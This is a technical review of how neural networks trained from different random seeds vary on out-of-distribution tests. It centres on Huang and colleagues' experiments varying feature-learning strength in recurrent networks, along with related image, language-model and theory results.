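Jordan also doubled the learning rate from 0.5 to 1.0. The standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but after the correction for luck the variance between networks was about five times as large. Huang and colleagues raised the learning rate in step with γ when they varied feature learning, so the learning rate could account for some of the extra spread they found. However, Jordan's experiment used ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

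In the second, Jordan lowered average accuracy to 87.5% either by removing 80% of the training images or by turning off data augmentation, which randomly flips, shifts and partly covers the images during training. The variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation as with fewer images. Two groups of networks can thus have the same average error but very different spreads, depending on how their training was weakened.

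#### Provable stability

The gap between the spread on a harder test and the in-distribution spread is largest for provable stability. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports a standard deviation of almost 29 points in provable stability across ten networks that classified handwritten digits, but only 0.057 points in accuracy. The researchers stopped each training run when test accuracy reached 99.4%, which guarantees that the accuracies will be close. Huang and colleagues likewise stopped at a fixed training loss. Such stopping rules partly explain the small in-distribution spread, so the ratio of the two spreads exaggerates the effect of the harder test.

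The spread also depended on how large a change to the image the proof had to cover. As that change grew, the average share of provably stable answers fell from 82% to 54% and then 22%, while the standard deviation rose from 22 points to 29 and then fell to 21. The standard deviation was largest when about half of the proofs succeeded. The spread could similarly peak at some delay length, and changing γ could move that peak toward or away from the one length tested.

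A second set of ten networks, which detected frost in photographs of Mars, had a standard deviation between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six sizes of change. Since the test used only 100 images, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points. Most of the Mars results are therefore weak evidence that the networks differed from one another, though the digit classifiers clearly did.

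### Language models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 networks to decide whether one sentence implies another. Each network started as the same pretrained language model, BERT, with a small new classifier on top, and only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples varied. On new examples from the training distribution, every network scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of networks agreed on 93% of answers on average.

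McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on sentence pairs designed to expose the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network using the shortcut would answer "yes". Guessing would give 50% accuracy on pairs of this kind. Across the 100 networks, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points.

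The same shortcut produced almost no spread in scores on passive sentences. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers, and no network scored above 4% on such pairs. So the networks, after the same training and within a single dataset, all shared this failure but differed in the other. We can't infer from a low average score whether the seeds disagree.

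These 100 networks also fall into two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who compared the networks' weights. They found that networks that did well on the word-overlap pairs lay in one region of low training loss and those that did badly lay in another, with higher loss between the two. The first group used sentence structure, while the second treated a sentence more or less as an unordered collection of words. The standard deviation of 12 points for the word-overlap pairs as a whole doesn't show this division.

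McCoy and colleagues suspected that the networks would have varied more if BERT had been pretrained afresh each time. D'Amour and colleagues tried this with a larger version of BERT. They pretrained it from five seeds, then trained each result 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. They also measured how strongly each network's tendency to link occupations with men or women correlated with US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 on the pronoun task and from 0.3 to 0.7 on a second task, judging how similar two sentences are. In both tasks, the pretraining seed had a statistically significant effect on the correlation, so some of the differences came from pretraining.

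*PolyPythias* covers complete pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across seeds, except for two of the largest models, whose training loss had suddenly spiked. Individual answers were less alike. By the end of training, Cohen's kappa between seeds was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always agree. If both models chose evenly among four options, a kappa of 0.5 would mean they gave the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

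Agreement between seeds fell from about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps to 0.5 by step 10,000, while accuracy rose. Other researchers have found that language models begin by relying on how common each word is, which would lead different seeds to similar answers. What the models learned next evidently differed more between seeds. These results show that networks can improve and become less alike at the same time, although the questions are not a controlled distribution shift, because the models trained on a very broad collection of text.

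#### When only some seeds succeed

In the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, where accuracies on longer problems formed a high and a low cluster, the share of seeds in each cluster depended on network size. Single-layer transformers all failed on the longer problems, despite perfect accuracy at the trained lengths. Above a certain size, some seeds succeeded, and their share rose gradually with network size until most did. Seeds therefore differed most at intermediate sizes.

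A second task, counting, is closer to the test that Huang and colleagues used. The transformers trained on sequences of up to 30 items and were tested on sequences of 60. For some ranges of size, larger networks did worse on average. The average among successful networks still improved, so the overall average fell because a smaller share succeeded. The higher average loss under stronger feature learning could arise in the same way.

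Scores can form separate clusters across seeds without any distribution shift. Zhao and colleagues took a pretrained language model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomized the weights in its final attention layer and output layer, and continued training it on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most networks never learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, some learned the format and the rest stayed near zero. Above 20%, all 80 scored at about the level of guessing or better. A model three times as large consistently reached that level at 10%. Training and testing used the same type of question, so the split reflects whether a network had learned the format at all.

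Zhao and colleagues varied the width and depth of the addition networks. Larger networks have more capacity, but width can also affect how far features move during training, and the experiments did not separate the two effects. Zhao and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including one by Qin and colleagues (2024), as further evidence that out-of-distribution performance can vary widely between runs.

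### Recurrent networks

Researchers training recurrent networks on small neuroscience tasks have more often compared how the networks work inside than how their losses vary on shifted data. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, with 30 seeds for each of 96 combinations of network type, activation function, size and penalty on large weights. Size and weight penalties may influence feature learning, but the experiment did not control its strength directly.

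One task was a three-channel version of the flip-flop task that Huang and colleagues also used. Each signal is +1 or −1, so there are eight combinations to remember, and a typical network represented them with eight stable fixed points. A stable fixed point is a pattern of activity that stays the same when no input arrives and recovers after a small disturbance. The geometry of the activity differed between types of network, but the fixed points and the routes between them were very similar. (The researchers left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, fewer than 10% of the total, which makes the similarity look slightly greater than it was.)

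A memory stored at a stable fixed point does not fade with time, so networks that share this mechanism should cope similarly with longer gaps between signals. It would be useful to check whether Huang and colleagues' flip-flop networks still had these fixed points at high γ. If some did not, that would be a concrete reason for failure on longer trials.

Other tasks can be solved by a wider range of mechanisms. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms on command. Every network used a largely separate group of neurons for the slowest rhythm, but the three faster rhythms shared neurons in ways that varied between training runs. These internal differences need not affect a network's output on new data, so they are only indirect evidence about behaviour.

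McCoy and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that measured behaviour. Weber and colleagues (2018) trained 50 networks to replace symbols in a sequence. All scored above 99% in distribution, but on the out-of-distribution test where they varied most, accuracy ranged from near 0% to over 90%. Liška and colleagues (2018) trained 5,000 recurrent networks to look up answers in tables and then tested them on new combinations of lookups. Most failed and a small number did well, so a sample of 50 seeds might have included none that did well.

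#### Distinct solutions in the same task

The clearest evidence of separate solutions in recurrent networks comes from Turner and colleagues, whose looping and resting networks illustrated underspecification earlier. They also trained 10,000 two-neuron networks from random starting weights. Each network's activity starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) after 10 units of time. The networks learned several kinds of solution, which can behave differently on longer trials. In one, the activity settles near the target; in another, it circles around a loop that passes near the target; and in a third, it passes through the target and then decays to zero.

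All three have a low training loss, because the loss depends only on the position at time 10. Suppose we also require the network to be at the target at time 20. The first network would still be close, the second could be anywhere on its loop, and the third would have moved away toward zero. Their losses would differ greatly, although all three fitted the training task about equally well. Turner and colleagues traced the type of solution back to the starting weights. They also found that some solutions form isolated groups, so gradually changing a solution in one group into a solution in another would raise the training loss along the way.

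Turner and colleagues trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 neurons on each of their three larger tasks, and stopped training when the mean squared error on 512 training trials reached 0.0001. They then simplified each network's activity into a diagram of the states it can reach, its output in each state, and how inputs or the passage of time move it between states. They counted networks with the same diagram as one type.

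| Task | Number of common types | Share of the 400 networks they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a time interval | 4 | 93% |
| Decide which of two intervals was longer | 4 | 88% |
| Delayed discrimination | 8 | 69% |

Delayed discrimination, which Huang and colleagues also used, appears to allow the most solutions. But the task has more possible inputs, so the method simplified its diagrams less, which could by itself have produced more types. The networks in each group also differed in size, so the shares do not measure the effect of the seed alone.

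The mixture of solutions depended on the type of network. When Turner and colleagues repeated the interval-reproduction task with gated recurrent units, which have extra controls over what the network remembers, the most common solution was one that none of the 400 basic networks had found. Changing γ might alter the mixture too. If stronger feature learning made several solutions common where one had dominated, the spread on longer trials would increase even if no individual network overfitted more.

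Networks trained on a fourth task, context-dependent integration, did not fall into such types. In this task, the network receives two noisy signals and must keep a running total of whichever one a cue selects. All the networks solved it in roughly the same way and differed only in degree. Turner and colleagues suggest that tasks that require an informative output at every step allow fewer solutions than tasks that require an answer only at the end. By that reasoning, flip-flop networks should resemble each other more than delayed-discrimination networks.

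Turner and colleagues also measured the integration networks' errors on specially designed inputs. These errors varied considerably even among networks with very low training loss. Extended training lowered the training loss in steps, and the variation on the designed inputs fell with each step, though it remained much larger than the variation in training loss. If longer training had caused increasing overfitting to the training distribution, we would expect the variation to grow, but for this task at least, it shrank as the networks fit that distribution more closely.

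## Varying feature learning in recurrent networks: procedure and results

Huang and colleagues varied the strength of feature learning while keeping the task fixed, which the studies of seed variability described so far did not do. They controlled this strength with a single setting, γ. The experiment is part of a larger project of 3,400 recurrent networks, in which they also varied task complexity, the number of units and penalties on the weights.

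### Tasks, training and test

The four tasks are small versions of problems that neuroscientists study in animals.

| Task | Input | Correct output | Usual solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop memory | Occasional signals of +1 or −1 on each channel, with 0 in between | The last signal on that channel | A stable fixed point for each combination of signals |
| Delayed discrimination | Two pulses with strengths from 2 to 10, 5 to 20 steps apart | +1 if the second pulse is stronger, −1 if it is weaker | A separate fixed point for each strength of the first pulse |
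| Sine wave generation | A constant number that stands for a frequency | A sine wave of that frequency | A loop of activity for each frequency |
| Path integration | Direction and speed at each step, from a random starting point in a bounded arena | Current position | A sheet of fixed points that serves as a map of the arena |

Delayed discrimination requires the most memory of the four tasks. Huang and colleagues measured this by training a separate small network to make predictions from a limited number of past steps, and finding the number beyond which its error stopped falling. That number was 1 for flip-flop memory and path integration, 2 for sine waves and 25 for delayed discrimination. Path integration needs only 1 step because the current position and velocity are enough to calculate the next position.

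For each task and each value of γ, the procedure was as follows:

1. Start 50 networks from different random weights.
2. Train each network with Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for every weight, until its mean squared error on the training set reaches a threshold. Each task has its own threshold, near the level at which the error stops improving.
3. Allow three more epochs (passes through the training set), then stop.
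4. Compare the networks' internal activity and their recurrent weights.
5. Test each network with a doubled delay in delayed discrimination, or a doubled trial length in the other tasks, and calculate the standard deviation of the 50 losses.

Because of the threshold, all the networks for a task finish with roughly the same training loss, so differences on the longer trials should not simply reflect how well each network learned the training task.

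Doubling the trial length is a much harsher test in some tasks than in others. If a network's sine wave runs slightly fast and is 0.1 radians ahead at the end of a training trial, its squared error there, averaged over a cycle, is 1 − cos(0.1), or about 0.005. At the end of a trial twice as long, the wave is 0.2 radians ahead and the error is about 0.020, four times as large. The error is 0.5 if the wave dies out and 2 if it runs half a cycle out of step, so networks that have all lost the correct wave can still have very different losses.

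Doubling the length should matter little in flip-flop memory, as long as the networks store their signals at stable fixed points.

### Maximal update parameterisation

To vary γ, Huang and colleagues replaced the basic network with one that follows the maximal update parameterisation (μP), a set of rules for scaling a network's output, starting weights and learning rate. The output at time t is

f(t) = 1/(γN) · W_readout · φ(h(t)),

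where h(t) is the hidden state, N is the number of units, φ is a squashing function such as tanh, and W_readout contains the readout weights.

The network computes each output by multiplying the activity of each unit by a readout weight, adding up the N products, and dividing the sum by N and by γ. The output is therefore the average product divided by γ, so for an output of 1, the average product must equal γ.

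Suppose a network has 128 units, each with an activity of 0.5 or −0.5 on a particular trial, and random readout weights of 1 or −1. The positive and negative products nearly cancel, so their average starts close to zero. With γ = 0.1, the average has to rise to 0.1. Shifting every readout weight by 0.2 in the right direction achieves this without changing the activity. With γ = 2, each readout weight would have to shift by 4 if the activity stayed the same. Gradient descent also changes the weights that produce the activity, and if it pushes the activity to 1 or −1, a shift of 2 is enough. A smaller output therefore forces larger changes inside the network. Since tanh cannot exceed 1, some of the extra change has to occur in the readout, so not all of it is feature learning.

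#### Scaling the recurrent weights

The hidden state follows the rule

h(t+1) = (1 − τ) · h(t) + τ · [ (1/N) · J · φ(h(t)) + U · x(t) ],

where J contains the recurrent weights, U contains the input weights, and τ sets how quickly the state changes. The entries of J start as random numbers with variance N. For 128 units, this gives them a typical size of about 11, much larger than usual, but the rule then divides their combined effect by 128.

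At the start, the random contributions from 128 units partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of N. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects add up in proportion to N. Dividing by N makes the effect of training independent of width, and the large starting values keep this division from making the random part disappear. Under another common scaling, very wide networks become lazy because tiny changes to many weights are enough to fit the task. Under μP, a given γ should have a similar effect at any width.

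#### Scaling the learning rate

The learning rate is η = γ · η₀, where η₀ is a constant. Because the output is divided by γ, the weights have to move about γ times as far to change it by the same amount. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of the gradient, so multiplying the rate by γ compensates. Plain gradient descent would need a factor of γ², because dividing the output by γ also divides the gradients by γ.

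We can see why step size needs to scale with γ in the earlier model with two weights that both start at 1. Each weight had to move by about 0.005 when γ = 0.01 and by 2 when γ = 8. If step sizes were equal, training at γ = 8 would take 400 times as many steps as training at γ = 0.01, but with step sizes proportional to γ, it takes about half as many.

The scaling keeps training times comparable, at least in this model, but γ and the learning rate always change together. The learning rate alone can alter how much results differ between seeds, as it did in Jordan's image classifiers. Holding the learning rate fixed would not isolate feature learning either, because networks with a high γ would then learn much more slowly.

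#### Differences from the basic network

The basic network applies tanh after combining the recurrent and input signals, while the μP network applies φ to the hidden state before the recurrent weights act on it. Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Miller and Fumarola that the continuous-time versions of these two designs are equivalent after a change of variables. They add that, for trained networks, the equivalence depends on matching the starting weights, learning rate and readout. The effects of γ are therefore worth checking in the basic design too.

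### Checking that γ changes feature learning

Huang and colleagues used two measures to confirm that a larger γ produced stronger feature learning. The weight-change norm is the distance between a network's starting weights W₀ and final weights W_T:

‖W_T − W₀‖_F = √[ sum of (final weight − starting weight)² ].

In a network with 128 units, changing each of the 16,384 recurrent weights by 0.01 gives the same norm of the weight change, 1.28, as changing a single weight by 1.28. The norm includes all movement, whether or not it affects what the network computes. A higher learning rate can also make weights fluctuate more during training, which would increase the norm even if the features were no better suited to the task.

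Kernel alignment measures a change in how the network learns from one input to another. It uses the neural tangent kernel K, a table with one row and one column for each input. The entry for inputs i and j is the product of two gradients, and it tells us how much a small training step on input j changes the output for input i. Kernel alignment compares the table before training, K₀, with the table afterwards, K_f:

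KA = Tr(K_f · K₀) / ( ‖K_f‖_F · ‖K₀‖_F ).

Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if training only rescaled the table and lower if it changed the table's pattern.

For example, with two inputs, the starting table might have 1 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, so a step on one input has no effect on the other. If training doubles every entry, the alignment is 4/(2.83 × 1.41) = 1. If training instead produces a table with 1 in all four entries, a step on either input affects both equally, and the alignment is 2/(2 × 1.41) = 0.71.

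Neither kernel alignment nor the weight-change norm is sufficient alone. In the two-weight model with γ = 8, the feature weight grows from 1 to 3, but with a single input the kernel alignment is exactly 1, because the kernel has only one entry and training can only rescale it. The weight-change norm would detect that growth but, unlike kernel alignment, could not show whether the network had begun to treat different inputs alike.

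As γ increased, the weight-change norm rose and kernel alignment fell, so raising γ strengthened feature learning as intended. But γ is not a direct measure of feature learning, as Huang and colleagues note. Doubling γ may not double the change in features, and the same γ may change features more in one task than in another. Plotting the OOD losses against measured kernel alignment as well as γ would make the tasks easier to compare.

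### Dynamics and weights

Stronger feature learning made the networks' internal dynamics more alike. Huang and colleagues measured this with Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA). They recorded each network's hidden state throughout the training trials and kept the main components, which accounted for 99% of the variance. They then fitted a matrix A that predicts how the activity will develop from its recent history. The distance between two networks is

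minimum over Q of ‖A₁ − Q · A₂ · Q⁻¹‖_F,

where Q is a rotation. Trying all rotations removes differences that arise only because two networks spread the same activity over their units in different ways. A group of 50 networks has 1,225 pairs, and the average distance over these pairs fell as γ rose.

Huang and colleagues' explanation is that networks with a low γ keep their random starting features, while networks with a high γ replace them. However, similarity depends on the measure, and SVCCA, an alternative to DSA that compares patterns of activity but ignores their order in time, showed no such uniform trend. They prefer DSA for recurrent networks because these networks compute through changes in their activity over time.

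The dynamics could become more alike while the OOD losses spread out because the dynamics came from training trials and the losses from longer ones. Small differences in dynamics can also have large effects over time. Suppose one network multiplies a stored value by 0.99 at every step and another multiplies it by 1.01, so that their one-number versions of A differ by only 0.02. After 20 steps, a stored value of 1 has become 0.82 in the first network and 1.22 in the second, and after 40 steps the values are 0.67 and 1.49. Comparing the networks' dynamics on the longer trials would show whether the dynamics diverge there or only the readouts go wrong.

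The recurrent weights, by contrast, differed more between networks as γ increased. Because the order of the units has no effect on the output, Huang and colleagues compared two networks by searching for the renumbering of units that brought their recurrent weights closest together, then measuring the remaining distance.

We would expect this if networks travel further from unrelated starting points. Suppose that two sets of weights begin 10 units apart and move in directions unrelated to each other or to the original gap. If each moves 1 unit, the final distance is √(100 + 1 + 1), or about 10.1. If each moves 10 units, it is √(100 + 100 + 100), or about 17.3. The greater distance does not imply that the networks solve the task differently, and it is no reason to expect them to behave differently on longer trials.

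### Losses on longer trials

The standard deviation of the OOD losses increased with γ. In the main text, Huang and colleagues present this as a general effect of stronger feature learning. In an appendix, they plot the mean against the standard deviation and report that both rose in delayed discrimination, sine wave generation and path integration, but they do not list flip-flop memory.

The evidence for a joint rise in mean and spread therefore covers three of the four tasks. Because the flip-flop task is omitted, its networks may have shown a rise in spread alone, in the mean alone, or in neither. An exception would make sense if those networks kept their stable fixed points. A flat result would then give little evidence about whether they had overfitted to other features of the training distribution, such as how often the signals arrive.

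The abstract of the published version leaves the question open. In it, Huang and colleagues describe "mixed effects on behavior", a phrase that refers to both task complexity and feature learning. It could mean that results differed between tasks, or that greater complexity reduced the spread while stronger feature learning increased it.

The discussion of the results also contains a contradiction. Huang and colleagues first write that networks with a high γ "converge to consistent dynamics and behavior", and then that these networks' OOD behaviour is more variable. The two statements are compatible if the first is about behaviour on the training task. But the similar sentence in their 2026 summary can't be read that way because, as noted earlier, it is about OOD behaviour. In their figure captions, they also say that the OOD losses became more variable, so that is the result to explain.

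#### Uncertainty in the plotted results

The shaded bands in the main plots extend one standard error either side of each value, whereas a 95% confidence interval extends about two. If the bands for two values of γ are equally wide and only just fail to overlap, the difference has a p-value of about 0.16, so a visible gap between bands is not enough to establish a difference.

The bands for the dynamics and weights may be misleading for another reason. Each network appears in 49 of the 1,225 pairs, so the distances are not independent, and a standard error calculated as if they were would be too small. Resampling whole networks, as described earlier for the OOD losses, avoids this problem.

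The measure of spread may also matter. In an early version of the project, Huang and colleagues measured behavioural variability with the coefficient of variation, whereas the γ results use the standard deviation. The coefficient can fall while the standard deviation rises, as in the earlier example.

#### How far the behavioural result was checked

Huang and colleagues repeated the γ experiment in networks with the standard parameterisation and found qualitatively the same effects, but they report these only for dynamics and weights. The same is true of an extension to a chaotic system. The evidence that OOD loss and its spread increase therefore comes only from the original μP networks. We don't yet know whether they also increase under the standard parameterisation, which most researchers in this area use.

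The test also involved only one kind of shift, to trials twice as long as those in training. We might expect a network that has fitted its training distribution too closely to fail on stronger pulses, noisier inputs or different switching rates too. If high-γ networks failed only on longer trials, a specific problem with maintaining activity over time would explain this better than a general tendency to overfit.

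### Whether the networks saw new trials

Huang and colleagues do not report their recurrent networks' loss on new trials from the training distribution, which would show whether the networks had overfit the training examples. They report held-out error only for the small prediction network they used to estimate each task's memory demand.

They also do not state whether they generated new trials during training or reused a fixed set. Their wording suggests a fixed set, because they count training in epochs and recorded hidden states for "every trial in the training set". But many programmers would also use "the training set" for trials that are generated anew each epoch. The stopping rule is unclear too, since the early version describes training until the loss levelled off on the test set, while the 2026 summary by Huang and colleagues puts the threshold on the training set. The code that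 accompanies the paper should settle the matter.

If every trial was new, the training loss measures how well the networks handle new trials from the training distribution. Networks that stopped at the same training loss would therefore perform about equally well on that distribution. Memorizing training examples could not explain a higher loss on longer trials, but overfitting to the distribution would still be possible.

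If the networks trained repeatedly on a fixed set of trials, networks with the same training loss could have memorized different amounts. Some of the extra loss of high-γ networks on longer trials could then come from ordinary overfitting, which more training trials could reduce. Measuring the saved networks' loss on a few thousand newly generated trials would test for this without retraining.

Sine wave generation needs separate treatment because overfitting to the training examples is largely the same as overfitting to the training distribution in this task. The input is constant, the output wave always starts at the same phase, and training uses a limited number of equally spaced frequencies. With one channel and ten frequencies, there are only ten different trials. A new draw from the training distribution would repeat one of them, so it could not detect memorization. Testing on frequencies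 between the trained ones could detect it, but those frequencies lie outside the training distribution.

### How closely the training losses matched

To check whether the stopping rule produced similar training losses, Huang and colleagues calculated the coefficient of variation of the final training loss across seeds. In sine wave generation, it was 3.5%, 3.9%, 10.9% and 11.7% at four increasing values of γ. The losses were about three times as variable at the two highest values as at the two lowest. With 50 networks per group, a ratio this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

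The absolute differences are small because the training losses are small. If the mean loss were 0.01, these percentages would correspond to standard deviations of 0.00035 to 0.00117.

One possible cause is the stopping rule. Training continues for three epochs after a network reaches the threshold, and networks with a higher learning rate may change more in that time. For example, if the threshold is 0.01, a network whose loss falls by 1% per epoch finishes at 0.0097, while one whose loss falls by 5% finishes at 0.0086. If the speed of this decline varies across seeds, the final losses vary too. Networks can also overshoot the threshold by different amounts in the epoch when they first cross it. Both effects could also lower the average training loss at high γ, which the coefficient of variation would not show.

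Two simple cases show how much of the greater spread on longer trials this mismatch could explain. If all of the loss comes from a steady frequency error, doubling the trial length multiplies every network's final squared error by about four. The mean and standard deviation grow by the same factor, so the coefficient of variation stays at 11.7%. If the errors grow exponentially and networks differ only in the rate of growth, a network with a training loss 10% above average has an OOD loss about 21% above average, which raises the coefficient to about 25%. In these simple cases, a much higher OOD coefficient would need another source of variation.

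However, the part of the loss that grows with time may be a small part of the total. Suppose that two networks each have a constant error of 0.009, plus an error that quadruples on longer trials. In training, this second error is 0.001 in one network and 0.002 in the other. Their training losses are then 0.010 and 0.011, a gap of 10%, while their losses on the longer trials are 0.013 and 0.017, a gap of about 31%. If the constant errors were instead 0.010 and 0.009, the training losses would be equal but the OOD losses would still differ.

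Plotting OOD loss against training loss for each network would show how much the mismatch matters. If networks with a higher training loss also do worse on longer trials, we can adjust for this and see whether the effect of γ remains. If high-γ networks have a lower training loss but a higher OOD loss, that would be consistent with overfitting but would not by itself prove it.

### Differences in training time

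Stronger feature learning usually takes more training steps. A lazy network can combine features it already has, while a rich network first has to build useful ones, often while its loss barely improves. Multiplying the learning rate by γ partly offsets this slowdown. In the two-weight model it more than offsets it, but that model doesn't have to find the right features, so it is a poor guide to how long a real network will take to train.

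Because Huang and colleagues stopped training at a loss threshold, groups with different values of γ may have trained for different numbers of steps, which they do not report. Longer training on a fixed set of trials repeats each trial more often and gives the network more opportunity to memorize it, whereas longer training on newly generated trials exposes the network to more of the training distribution.

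Training time can affect OOD behaviour in either direction. The recurrent language model of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu handled longer text well until late in training, then failed on it. In the context-dependent integration networks of Turner and colleagues, longer training reduced the variation between networks on specially designed inputs. So even if high-γ networks trained for longer, we could not assume that the extra training made them worse on longer trials.

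We can save each network at regular intervals and record its training loss and number of steps. This is better than only training every group for the same number of steps, since some groups would then finish with a higher training loss than others. We can then compare values of γ twice, once at equal training loss and once at equal training time. If the OOD losses are higher and more variable at high γ in both comparisons, neither training loss nor the number of steps is likely to be the whole explanation.

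## Why stronger feature learning can raise average loss out of distribution

Stronger feature learning fits a network's internal features more closely to its training task. Huang and colleagues found that networks with stronger feature learning had a higher average loss on longer trials of the same task. Several mechanisms could explain this, but most of the evidence for them comes from image classifiers, and much of the theory of recurrent networks predicts the opposite result.

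### Features that the training task does not need

Suppose we train a network to classify coloured shapes by shape. Strong feature learning can amplify its internal signals for shape and let those for colour fade. This helps the network classify shapes in unusual colours. But if we then train a new readout to classify colours from the same features, it will have little information about colour to use.

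Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, found a pattern of this kind. They trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and varied feature learning by dividing the network's output by a number that plays the same role as γ. They then tested the networks on three sets of images. One of these, CIFAR-100, has 100 classes that do not occur in CIFAR-10, so they used a linear probe, which keeps the features fixed and trains a new linear readout.

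| Test images | Difference from training | Readout | Accuracy as feature learning grew stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | Original | Kept improving |
| CIFAR-10C | Noise, blur, fog and other corruptions | Original | Kept improving |
| CIFAR-100 | Different classes | New | Rose, then fell sharply |

Accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over five seeds, rose when the divisor was about 0.1 and fell when it was about 1. Dividing by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the fall occurred at an ordinary output scale.

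#### The geometric account

To explain the fall, Chou and colleagues examined the activity in the last layer before the readout. The activity patterns for all images of one class form a cloud of points. A quantity called capacity measures how easily a linear readout can separate such clouds, and is approximately

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D.

Here R is the radius of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from zero, and D is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud varies. With R = 1 and D = 10, the capacity is 0.20. Raising R to 1.5 lowers the capacity to 0.14, and raising D to 15 instead lowers it to 0.13.

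The two networks lost accuracy through different geometric changes. In VGG-11, the CIFAR-100 clouds had a larger radius under the strongest feature learning, and their points varied more along the directions of other clouds' centres. In ResNet-18, the number of dimensions increased instead.

This account describes how the classes came to overlap, but not why training on CIFAR-10 caused it. Capacity measures how well a linear readout can separate the classes, and a linear probe is a linear readout, so we should expect capacity and probe accuracy to fall together. Training plausibly discarded features needed for CIFAR-100, but Chou and colleagues did not test this directly.

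#### Why the kind of shift matters

Longer trials resemble CIFAR-10C more than CIFAR-100, because the task and the readout stay the same. To answer correctly after a delay of 40 steps, a network needs information about the strength of the first pulse, as it did in training. Losing features that were useless in training should therefore do little harm. Losing them would matter if we trained a new readout to decode something else, such as the length of the delay.

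A longer delay differs from a corrupted image because the network has to keep its activity stable for more steps than it was trained on, so a feature can be present at step 20 and gone by step 40. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks on three small decision and memory tasks, but they varied the structure of the starting weights instead of the output scale, and they did not test longer trials. Their results on images show that strong feature learning can harm performance under one shift and help under another, but we cannot predict from them what will happen on longer trials.

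### Distorting features that already work

Earlier work started with networks whose features were already good. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues adapted pretrained networks to new tasks either by training only a new readout or by training every weight (fine-tuning). Across ten datasets with a distribution shift, fine-tuning was on average about 2 percentage points more accurate in distribution than training only the readout, but about 7 points less accurate out of distribution.

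A small extension of the two-weight model shows how this can happen. The output is now a·(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and the correct answer is x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has left w₁ = w₂ = 1, which is ideal, but the new readout weight starts at a = 0.5. In the training data, x₂ is always 0.

If we train only the readout, a rises to 1 and the network is correct on every input. If we train all the weights at the same rate, a rises to about 0.83 and w₁ to about 1.20. Their product is 1, so training loss is zero. But w₂ stays at 1 because it never affects the training loss, so for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the output is about 0.83 instead of 1. More training examples with x₂ = 0 would not correct this.

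Kumar and colleagues found a remedy that fits this explanation. They trained the readout first and then fine-tuned the whole network, so that the features would change less. This raised out-of-distribution accuracy by about 10 points over fine-tuning alone.

Huang and colleagues' networks started from random weights, so they had no good features to distort at first. The mechanism could still apply later if a network developed a memory that worked on long trials and further training then damaged it, roughly as in Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's recurrent language model.

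### Aligning too closely with the training examples

Features can also become too specific to the training examples, which raises the loss even without a distribution shift. Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues made an early case for this in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022). They compared lazy networks with networks that learn features, and argued that feature learning can make a network rely on a few sharp features. If the correct answer changes smoothly with the input, many broad features approximate it better. This could explain why fully connected networks often classify images better in the lazy regime, as Geiger and colleagues had found.

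Petrini and colleagues mainly compared the two extremes of feature-learning strength. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) tested strengths between them in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* and found that an intermediate one worked best. They trained VGG-19 and three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, multiplying each network's output by a constant c. A smaller c means stronger feature learning, so c corresponds to 1/γ.

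One network trained on CIFAR-100 reached a best test accuracy of 53.57% at the default scale (c = 1) and 59.76% at c = 1/16, but accuracy fell again at smaller values of c. Accuracy peaked below the default scale in all the networks, so stronger feature learning than usual helped, but only up to a point.

Two details of the experiment make the result more convincing. Yeom and colleagues varied the learning rate separately from c, whereas Huang and colleagues always changed it together with γ. Yeom and colleagues also recorded each network's best test accuracy during training, so the fall in accuracy beyond the optimum was not due to training for too long. However, they used only three seeds per setting and no data augmentation, and all the test images came from the training distribution.

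#### Two phases of training

To explain the optimum, Yeom and colleagues analysed a two-class classifier with one hidden layer. Each training example is a signal plus Gaussian noise, and the signal points in opposite directions for the two classes. They controlled feature learning by changing the size of the starting weights. They proved that, for networks of this type, shrinking the starting weights has the same effect as shrinking the output, if we adjust the learning rate to match.

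When the starting weights are small, training has two phases:

1. Each active neuron turns toward the average of the training examples in one class. The loss hardly falls, because the weights are still too small to produce much output.
2. The weights grow and the loss falls. The neurons keep roughly the direction they reached in the first phase.

Smaller starting weights make the first phase longer, so the neurons end up closer in direction to the training average. Their remaining angle from it shrinks with the square root of the starting scale. Yeom and colleagues treat the neurons' direction as nearly constant in the second phase, an approximation they supported with simulations.

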